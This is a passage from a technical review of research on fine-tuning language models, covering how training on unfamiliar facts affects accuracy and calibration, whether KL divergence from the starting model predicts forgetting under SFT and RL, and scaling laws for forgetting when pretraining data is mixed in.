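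The blind guess helps to explain why a model can be calibrated but inaccurate. For example, assigning 25% to each of four options is calibrated but nearly useless. The same can happen with open-ended questions. Suppose a model trains on the birthplaces of many obscure people, 10% of whom were born in London. If it learns only that frequency, its most likely answer for any unfamiliar person is "London", with 10% confidence. If London is right 10% of the time, the model is calibrated, but someone who sees only the answer gets a plausible falsehood nine times out of ten.

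RL produces a different blind guess, which depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. Guessing is therefore better than declining in the first version and worse in the second, and the models behaved accordingly on unfamiliar questions. When declining scores 0, answering has a higher average score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

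Gekhman and colleagues tried "I don't know" labels too, on a training set that was half Unknown:

| Labels on Unknown questions | Stage | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Right answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | early stop | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | early stop | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
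| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

With the new labels, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer no longer fell with longer training. The model gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because it declined some questions that the other model answered correctly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

### Later tests of the accuracy result

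Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown answers. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

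They also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, some of which happened to contain facts. Accuracy on other facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, so the effect is not limited to quiz questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the original result with open-domain instruction data.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which facts a model had seen instead of inferring what it knew from its answers. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught the model the facts for 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then used half of those people for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 were new to the model when fine-tuning began.

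When every fine-tuning example of one type, such as universities, was about an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. It fell less when some examples of that type were about familiar people. A small amount of unfamiliar data could therefore do considerable harm if the fine-tuning set contained nothing else on a subject, and the overall percentage of unfamiliar data would not reveal this.

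Dang and colleagues' models made only three passes over the data, so stopping early does not always prevent the damage. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues' all-Unknown model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at its early stopping point. Dang and colleagues mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had only recently learned the invented facts, which may have made those facts easier to disrupt.

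Much of the lost knowledge was probably still in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unfamiliar people, then on familiar ones, who made up 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate on the test people as one trained only on familiar people. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well. The final examples did not contain the test answers, so they must have helped the model retrieve facts it already had.

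These studies confirm that unfamiliar facts can reduce accuracy, but they do not test calibration, so they neither support nor contradict Wang and colleagues' main result. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unfamiliar people can harm calibration as well as accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged the facts the models had already stored.

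### Familiar facts and familiar wording

A text can be familiar because the model has already learned the facts in it or because the wording is similar to text it was trained on. The two often go together, but a model may have learned that a drug is taken once a day even if a pharmacy's phrasing of that fact is unfamiliar. The wording of "The patient was born in Leeds" may also be familiar when the model has learned nothing about the patient. Zucchet and colleagues make a related distinction between learning a fact well enough to use it in new sentences and memorizing the sentence that stated it.

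High perplexity can come from unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar facts. Wang and colleagues used log loss on the training answer to separate questions whose answers the model knew from those it didn't. On open-ended questions from HotpotQA, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.89 after brief training on the style of the answers. On medical questions, it rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Much of the initial loss evidently came from unfamiliar wording, so a dataset's high perplexity does not show that its facts are new. Unfamiliar wording may also cause forgetting, but that is a separate effect.

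Wording also influences where the damage from new facts appears, much more than meaning does. Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, then tested them on variants of it. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and 16.6% when the meaning was different. On variants with different wording, it fell by 6.7% and 5.9% respectively.

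They connect this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. After learning about unfamiliar people, the models paid less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. This resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess, which ignores who the question is about. If a model has learned to ignore the name in questions worded a certain way, it could also give bad answers to questions about familiar people that use the same wording.

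Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of names by teaching a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned the countries of both kinds perfectly. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

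They suggest that new facts interfere with stored ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. In a version with 10,000 facts, they made names progressively less realistic:

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two name pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One name piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
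| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The researchers measured similarity before fine-tuning, so the training did not create the pattern. A simple shortage of storage space is an unlikely explanation, because in that case a million identifiers should have displaced other facts too.

Kaplan and colleagues also consider it evidence against a learned habit of guessing, but that case is weaker. An identifier looks nothing like a city's name, so a model could learn one habit for identifiers and keep another for cities. The experiment also can't separate similar meaning from similar spelling, because "Bergadena" both sounds like a city and shares pieces with the names of real ones.

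### Can both findings be right?

A small example shows how one kind of training can be better for accuracy and another for calibration. Two copies of a model answer the same 100 questions, 60 on familiar subjects and 40 on unfamiliar ones. One copy trained on familiar facts and the other on unfamiliar facts:

| | Trained on familiar facts | Trained on unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions: right answers | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
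| Familiar questions: confidence | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Unfamiliar questions: right answers | 18 of 40 (45%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Unfamiliar questions: confidence | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Someone who acts on every answer is better off with the model trained on familiar facts, which makes 25 mistakes instead of 40. A system that acts automatically whenever confidence is at least 0.8 would accept all 100 of that model's answers, and 25% of them would be wrong. It would accept 60 of the other model's answers, and 12 of those, or 20%, would be wrong.

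Raising the threshold to 0.9 would change the conclusion again, because the model trained on familiar facts would give 57 right answers and only 3 wrong ones. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than lost knowledge. But the example works only if confidence still separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and Wang and colleagues found that training on known data weakened the separation between right and wrong answers.

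The studies also differ in how long they trained. Wang and colleagues list a batch size of two, so if they did not combine batches, 600 steps would cover about 1,200 examples. Gekhman and colleagues reached their early stopping point after roughly 31,000 to 61,000 examples and finished after 307,000. Training in the calibration study may therefore have ended before the stage at which unknown data most harms accuracy. Nobody has shown that the calibration benefit of unknown data would last through 50 passes, and memorizing single answers might well make the model overconfident about unknown data too.

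Wang and colleagues turned a medical multiple-choice dataset into open-ended questions and again found that calibration was worst with known data, which suggests the effect isn't specific to multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, though, they averaged the token probabilities to measure confidence. Semantic confidence, meaning confidence in what the answer says rather than its exact wording, would be a better test.

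According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose instruction data for Llama 3 to match what the model already knew, which should help protect its accuracy. But if Wang and colleagues are right, the same choice could make the model more overconfident.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this better by teaching one pretrained model facts about invented people, as Dang and colleagues did, and then fine-tuning copies of it on equal amounts of data. They would vary how familiar the facts are separately from how familiar the wording is. They would ask each test question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and record accuracy, ECE and AUROC throughout training. To see how much of the difference comes from learning speed, they would compare the copies both after the same number of steps and when they had learned the same share of their training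 answers.

There should be two sets of familiar facts, one drawn at random from everything the model had seen and one containing only the questions it already answered correctly. If the random set caused much less overconfidence than the other, selecting for correct answers would explain a good part of Wang and colleagues' result. If both sets caused similar overconfidence, the explanation based on timing would look stronger.

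The same experiment could help explain the lost facts. If new facts interfere with similar stored ones, accuracy should fall most for people whose names resemble those in the unfamiliar data, even when the question uses new wording. If the model has instead learned to guess after certain phrases, accuracy should fall wherever those phrases appear, regardless of the person's name.

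## Does distance from the starting model predict lost accuracy?

Distance from the starting model predicts lost accuracy to some extent. Models that drift further while learning a new task usually lose more accuracy on other tasks, and RL tends to cause less drift and less loss than SFT. The relationship is close in a small image classifier but looser in language models. Drift also doesn't reliably predict what a model gains. For example, training can bring a model's probabilities much closer to medical text without improving its answers to medical questions.

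### A proposed law of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. This would be useful because developers can measure that divergence during training but can't test every ability the model had before.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and RL, varying settings such as the learning rate. For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like SimpleRL and DAPO, scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. They rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge,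 misconceptions, instruction following and programming.

Accuracy on these benchmarks barely changed as the models improved at the new task with RL, but it fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small improvement came with a large loss of benchmark accuracy. Larger Qwen models (7 and 14 billion parameters) showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

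The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so some of the abilities at risk, such as following instructions, came from earlier fine-tuning. The results may not apply to a model that has only been pretrained.

### The toy task

Training language models to completion many times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied the law mainly in a small network. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity (odd or even). For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as an open-ended question can have several good answers. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

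Equally accurate models can drift by very different amounts. Suppose the starting model sees a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. After tuning, the model leaves a probability of 0.001 on every label it has learned to avoid:

| Labels the tuned model gives | KL(tuned‖starting) | KL(starting‖tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| all even labels equally | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.97 | 2.74 |
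| always 0 | 1.65 | 3.73 |

The SFT runs used labels like those in the last two rows, while RL rewarded any correct label. Across about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, forgetting followed the same curve for RL and both kinds of SFT. A quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in its internal activations had an $R^2$ of only 0.55.

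KL(starting‖tuned) predicted lost accuracy best. It is large when the tuned model rarely produces outputs that the starting model produced often. KL(tuned‖starting), which RLHF penalizes, did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two directions only on the toy task, so it is unclear which works better for language models.

A correlation isn't enough to establish that drift causes forgetting, so the researchers also ran SFT on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least possible drift. These labels keep the starting model's probabilities for the correct digits and rescale them to sum to one. (The paper minimizes KL from the starting model to the labels, which is infinite for any labels that rule out wrong digits, but minimizing KL in the other direction gives the rescaled labels described here.) SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting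 than RL did. SFT on labels produced by an RL-tuned network caused about as much forgetting as RL.

This is the best evidence that forgetting depends on what the model learns to output rather than on whether it learns through SFT or RL. But the low-drift labels were also more varied than the arbitrary ones, so the experiment changed two things at once.

### Why training on a model's own answers limits drift

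RL is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the current model. SFT is usually off-policy, because its training answers come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $S$ the set of correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\bigr) - \ln p(S)$$

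Here $p(\cdot\mid S)$ is the model's distribution after removing the wrong answers and rescaling. The last term is the same for every $q$, so $p(\cdot\mid S)$ has the least drift. Sampling answers from the model and keeping only the correct ones gives this distribution. The minimum drift is 0.105 nats if 90% of the model's answers are already correct, but 4.6 nats if only 1% are, so a hard task requires substantial drift whatever the method.

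RL repeats this process in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, it reaches, of all the fully correct solutions, the one with the lowest KL(tuned‖starting). Real networks don't meet those conditions, and an ordinary RL step favours correct answers that are already common. If both "daily" and "once" earn the reward in the tablet example, a step of size 1 raises the logit of "daily" by 0.07 and that of "once" by only 0.02. RL can therefore narrow the choice between good answers more than the theory suggests.

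RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A version of RL that trained only on the model's correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which penalizes wrong answers but takes its examples from other sources, behaved like SFT. Evidently, training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting, rather than penalizing wrong ones.

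Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion using four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each model on one task and tested it on others, including mathematics and safety. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
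|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL method also forgot little, although they learned the new tasks less well.

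However, generating training data from the starting model only once did not prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, kept the correct ones and ran two passes of SFT on them. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, even though the method should in theory lead to the solution with the least drift. One likely reason is that a few samples represent the whole distribution poorly, and repeated training pushes the model towards their exact wording. Generating new answers before each pass reduced forgetting to little or none.

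### Old abilities as separate peaks

The result is surprising given what SFT and RL minimize. SFT minimizes KL(target‖model), which is large when the model gives very low probability to any output the target contains. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖target), which penalizes such gaps less, so one might expect RL to lose old abilities more readily. Both divergences measure distance to the target distribution, whereas drift measures distance from the starting model.

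Chen and colleagues explain the puzzle with a simulation in which old knowledge and the new task are two peaks on a line. When the model had a single peak, it had to move away from the old-knowledge peak to reach the new-task peak. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with SFT's objective and 0.70 with RL's.

They then gave the model two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one partway to the new task. RL's objective moved the second peak to the new task and left the first nearly intact. SFT's objective also took probability from the old peak, and the overlap there fell by 0.12. When the new task was further away, RL's objective began to cause forgetting too. A language model that can already do many things probably resembles the two-peak case more closely.

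*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a similar two-peak model, the best solution under RL's objective keeps the old peak's full share of probability. But in both analyses, the target distribution includes the old peak. In real RL, the KL penalty puts the starting model's behaviour into the target, yet Chen and colleagues found that RL usually causes little forgetting even without the penalty. The two-peak model therefore only partly explains why RL causes so little forgetting.

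### How well the law holds in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a quadratic function of KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models, compared with 96% in the toy task. They attribute the difference to noisy measurements and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't show that noise is the cause.

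Chen and colleagues calculated KL(starting‖tuned) for 18 of their models and found a correlation of 0.52 with lost accuracy. That figure understates the relationship because it pools tasks on which KL has very different scales. Llama 3.2 1B had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost no accuracy on other tasks, but after SFT on MMLU it had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. The correlation within each task, calculated from the published figures for six models per task, is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

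Much of that correlation comes from the difference between RL and SFT. In every comparison, GRPO had both the least drift and the least forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues compared SFT on the model's own answers with SFT on a larger model's answers, the version that drifted more forgot less in four cases out of six. Drift may therefore be more useful for identifying a training method that causes little forgetting than for ranking two methods that cause more.

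*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More drift correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation used only six models, so even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

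Theory also gives a reason to expect exceptions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model's drift on an old task sets an upper limit on how much it can forget that task. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(starting‖tuned) is 0.02 nats over whole answers to old questions, accuracy on those questions can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Drift on the new task doesn't set such a limit unless the two tasks are similar.

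The proposed law presumably holds because both tasks use the same weights, so an update that greatly changes behavior on one is likely to disturb the other. In the toy task, training steps that caused more drift on digits also tended to move the weights in a direction that made the network worse at clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. Other researchers are already building on the law. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it when deriving how much extra forgetting a training method causes.

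### Familiar text and forgetting

Models tend to forget less when they train on text they already find likely. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested this by changing who wrote the training answers. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and retested it on GSM8K and IFEval:

| Training | New problems | GSM8K | IFEval |
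|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.1% | 90.1% | 80.6% |
| RL | 49.3% | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| SFT on final answers only | 30.3% | 21.8% | 57.2% |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0% | 85.8% | 64.4% |
| SFT on reasoning from the RL-tuned model | 53.4% | 90.3% | 80.0% |

The RL-tuned model's reasoning had lower perplexity under the starting model than GPT-4o's reasoning did. SFT on the RL-tuned model's reasoning taught the new task better and caused almost no forgetting. This again suggests that the text matters more than the training method.

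A related experiment makes it less likely that a difference in quality between the two sets of reasoning explains the result. The researchers took models that can read images and trained them to solve jigsaw puzzles, which the models never solved before training. They stopped one RL run early, when the model could solve fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and paired its reasoning with the correct answers. SFT on this data preserved old abilities about as well as SFT on reasoning from the fully trained model. Since the reasoning did not need to be good to preserve those abilities, its familiar style probably helped.

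The large drops in accuracy after training on final answers alone may partly reflect a change in how the models format their answers. In the jigsaw experiment, models trained this way often answered other questions with a bare list of numbers instead of the requested format, so they would score badly even if they could still work out the answer.

Zhang and colleagues use Ren and Sutherland's learning-dynamics framework to explain why familiar text helps. A small training step on text A changes the log probability of text B by the same amount as a step on B would change that of A. So if pretraining on general text made a certain way of reasoning more likely, training on that reasoning should do little to make the general text less likely.

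How much a model forgets can also depend on how much of the material it saw in pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tested this by mixing different amounts of music text into the pretraining data of small models, then training them all on music until they stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. Before the chemistry stage, the models had nearly the same log loss on music, but afterwards those that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. This was also true when the total amount of music text was fixed, although in that case moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage.

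Two models can therefore perform equally well on a subject but differ in how easily they forget it. A law based only on drift during the latest fine-tuning would not predict this difference.

### Predicting forgetting over a whole training run

The symmetry argument holds for one small step. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show that extending such local reasoning to a whole run is risky. They studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each fact they wanted to protect, they tracked the margin, the gap in log probability between the correct answer and the most probable alternative. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

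One study made small changes to language models' weights and measured how each margin responded. A linear model fitted to these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed on new data. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as any used to check the linear model.

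Su and Zhang could still use the measurements to identify some facts that were safe from forgetting. They derived an upper limit on the chance of forgetting each fact, allowing for changes during training in how the fact's margin responds. This limit held in all 112 test conditions, while a simpler version that ignored those changes failed in 14. The full version can give a guarantee only for facts whose margins are large compared with the change in their response, and it leaves the rest undecided.

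### Lower perplexity without higher accuracy

*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that moving a model with 0.1 billion parameters closer to a subject made it more accurate there. A developer might accept some forgetting in return for such a gain. The researchers continued pretraining the model on web text chosen for its similarity to medical exam questions. Perplexity on held-out text of the same kind fell from 27.3 early in this stage to 13.6 at the end, but average accuracy on three medical benchmarks was 29.9% before the stage and 30.0% near its end.

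Perplexity can halve without a model learning any facts, because most tokens in a passage don't depend on facts. Suppose a 100-token passage contains two tokens that state a fact, each with a loss of 6 nats. If the average loss on the other 98 falls from 3.0 to 2.3 as the model learns the style, perplexity drops from 21.3 to 10.7 even though the two factual tokens are as hard to predict as before.

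However, MedLLM is a weak test of whether domain text teaches facts. Guessing would score about 28% on these benchmarks, so the model had little measurable knowledge to begin with. The researchers also drew the medical text from the same web collection they used for pretraining. For each of three sets of exam questions, they kept the half of two million passages that was most similar to the questions, and the passages in that half can hardly all have been about medicine. The paper reports that the three selections barely overlapped, but three halves of one collection must overlap substantially.

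Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues offer a better test in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). They trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. At 18 points during training, they merged each model's weights with those of its starting model and tested the result.

Drift here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the token frequencies in the two models' answers. It captures changes in vocabulary but doesn't compare the models' probabilities in the same contexts. Drift reached 90% of its final value after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, and another language model's preference for the new answers levelled off after 1.7 billion. Accuracy on medical exam questions levelled off only after 3.5 billion, so the models picked up medical-sounding language before they finished learning medical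 facts.

These medians exclude models whose results were too noisy to fit a curve. The difference between preference and accuracy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Models that drifted more did not reliably gain more accuracy either. The smallest models moved furthest from their starting vocabulary. Of these, Qwen3 0.6B had one of the clearest accuracy gains, while Qwen2.5 0.5B became slightly less accurate. On HealthBench, which uses scoring rules written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores.

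Merging seemed to limit forgetting. Before merging, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on a German version of GSM8K had fallen from 71.2% to 57.9%, but the merged model scored 72.2%. All eight merged models matched or exceeded their starting models' averages on general benchmarks. Merging moves the weights partway back towards the starting model, so these results are consistent with less drift meaning less forgetting.

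### Forgetting tests can miss a loss of calibration

Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured calibration, and neither did the two medical studies. Stable accuracy doesn't show that calibration is stable. In the earlier two-answer example, training on a reward made a calibrated model 29 points overconfident without changing its most likely answer. KL(tuned‖starting) was only 0.31 nats, and a forgetting benchmark would show no loss.

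## What difference do dataset size and the size of the shift make?

More fine-tuning data usually causes more forgetting, and the effect is much stronger when the data is far from the pretraining data. Mixing in a little pretraining text removes most of the forgetting. The evidence on calibration is more limited, but it suggests that repeating examples many times harms calibration more than having few examples does.

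### A scaling law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text. They then fine-tuned all the weights on raw text from one of twelve domains, such as Wikipedia, legal opinions or company emails. They used five dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five levels of mixing, with general web text making up 0% to 5% of the training data. Every combination of model, domain, dataset size and mixing level makes 1,500 runs.

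They measured forgetting as the rise in log loss on general web text, and fitted one formula to each domain:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- $D$ is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning set. A larger $D$ means more forgetting, and $\beta$ sets how much more.
- $N$ is the number of parameters. Larger models forget less, and $\alpha$ sets how much less.
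- $p$ is the share of general text mixed in, and $B$ describes how well the mixing works.
- $A$ sets the overall scale for the domain.
- $E$ is a fixed rise that does not depend on the size of the model or the dataset.

The fixed rise is 0.05 or 0.06 nats in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. Fine-tuning in this study ran at about three times the final pretraining rate, which undid part of that reduction. The loss would also rise if the model trained on more of its pretraining text at the higher rate.

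### Why more data leads to more forgetting

More data was worse, even though a larger dataset gives a model less reason to memorize, because of how Bethune and colleagues compared the models. They took each model at its best checkpoint, where log loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, rather than after equal amounts of training.

With a small dataset, the best checkpoint comes early. The model sees the same text repeatedly, starts to memorize it, and soon gets worse on new text from the domain. With a larger dataset, it can keep improving for many more steps. Loss on general text rises throughout training, so a model whose best checkpoint comes later has forgotten more by then.

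Dataset size therefore affects forgetting mainly by changing how long training lasts. The formula describes forgetting when a developer stops training when the model performs best on the new domain. It does not imply that a model would forget more after 1,000 steps on a large dataset than on a small one.

### How size and shift interact

The exponents differ by domain, so the same increase in data has different effects. For a model with 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens of mathematics questions, with no general text mixed in, the middle term is

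$$389 \times \frac{3{,}000{,}000^{0.44}}{334{,}000{,}000^{0.74}} \approx 389 \times \frac{708}{2{,}030{,}000} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}$$

For Wikipedia, the same calculation gives 0.03 nats. The table shows results for a model of this size in five of the domains, calculated from the published constants. These figures exclude the fixed rise $E$, which is added separately.

| Domain | 3 million tokens | 30 million tokens | 30 million tokens, 1% general text |
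|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.029 |
| Wikipedia | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Abstracts from PubMed | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.013 |

Ten times as much data multiplies the mathematics term by 2.8 and the Wikipedia term by only 1.3. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of mathematics raises perplexity on general text by about half, including the fixed rise. A larger model, with 1.27 billion parameters, would forget about as much from 30 million tokens of mathematics as the smaller one does from 3 million.

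Training on a distant domain also raises the loss on general text more for each improvement on that domain. Bethune and colleagues fitted a second formula, for log loss on the new domain. According to the two formulas, going from 3 to 30 million tokens of mathematics lowers the loss on mathematics by about 0.10 nats and raises the loss on general text by 0.24. The same increase in Wikipedia text lowers the loss on Wikipedia by about 0.08 nats and raises the loss on general text by less than 0.01.

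The researchers did not measure how far each domain is from the pretraining text. They call mathematics very different and Wikipedia similar, which is reasonable, but the other domains are harder to classify this way. Most people would expect medical abstracts from PubMed to be further from ordinary web text than Wikipedia is, yet with 3 million tokens they cause less forgetting than Wikipedia. With 30 million tokens, they cause more. The ranking of domains by forgetting therefore depends on dataset size, so no single measure of distance could reproduce it at every size.

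The smallest figures in the table are also uncertain. The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss on general text. If that loss is about 3 nats, the error is about 0.015 nats, which is half the Wikipedia figure at 3 million tokens. Rounding in the published constants can also change each figure by up to about a fifth.

The larger models forgot less, but they were also pretrained on more text, since each model got roughly 100 pretraining tokens per parameter. The study can't separate the effect of model size from that of the extra pretraining data.

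### Mixing in pretraining text

Adding 1% of general text has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the number of parameters by $1 + 0.01B$. That factor is 92 for mathematics, where $B$ is 9,135, and 3.9 for Wikipedia, where $B$ is 287. At 3 million tokens, the mathematics term falls from 0.14 to 0.005 nats and the Wikipedia term from 0.03 to 0.016. With the fixed rise included, fine-tuning on either domain then raises the loss on general text by about 0.07 nats, so mixing removes nearly all of the difference between them.

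Bethune and colleagues interpret $B$ in terms of model capacity. In their view, the model uses some of its parameters for general text and the rest for the new domain, and it uses the general-text parameters far more efficiently because pretraining has already prepared them. They did not test this directly.

The gradient suggests a simpler explanation. As the model memorizes the fine-tuning text, the gradient from that text shrinks towards zero. If the model starts to forget general text, the gradient from the general examples grows. General examples that make up 1% of the data can then have far more than 1% of the influence on training.

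Only a small amount of general text is needed. In one run with 1% mixing, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of general text when it reached its best checkpoint, after about 1,800 steps. Less can be enough when the fine-tuning set is small and training is short. When the fine-tuning set was large and there was too little general text, the model saw the same general text so often that it began to memorize it too, and forgetting increased.

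Mixing in general text barely affected the best loss on the new domain, though the model took more steps to reach it. On a 900,000-token set of company emails, a moderate amount of general text even lowered the loss on new emails, probably because it slowed memorization. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a similar benefit when they kept total training steps fixed. At the best mix for each domain, mixing had the same effect as having 1.87 times the data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Their general corpus excludes code, and the code runs tolerated the least mixing.

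The two studies suggest that mixing in general text prevents the most forgetting when the new domain is far from the pretraining text, as mathematics was, but helps the model learn the new domain most when the two overlap. Neither study measured calibration. In the work by Shihab and colleagues described earlier, mixing in examples from previous tasks protected accuracy much better than it protected conformal coverage, so a developer should not assume that mixing keeps confidence reliable.

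### Forgetting and loss on the new task

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, proposed a different law, in which forgetting depends on how well the model has learned the new data:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx s - c \times \text{fine-tuning loss}$$

Kalajdzievski used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B chat, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. Each run lasted 260 steps and used either instructions with answers or 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Each 0.1-nat fall in fine-tuning loss came with a 0.17 rise in forgetting for the instructions and a 0.11 rise for the news. A straight line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news, regardless of the number of LoRA weights.

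Forgetting here means something close to model drift, measured as the tuned model's log loss on Wikipedia text when the target is the starting model's own prediction. A change counts as forgetting even if it does no harm. For example, after 200 steps on the instructions, accuracy on a set of science questions had fallen from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the starting model on only 67.2% of them.

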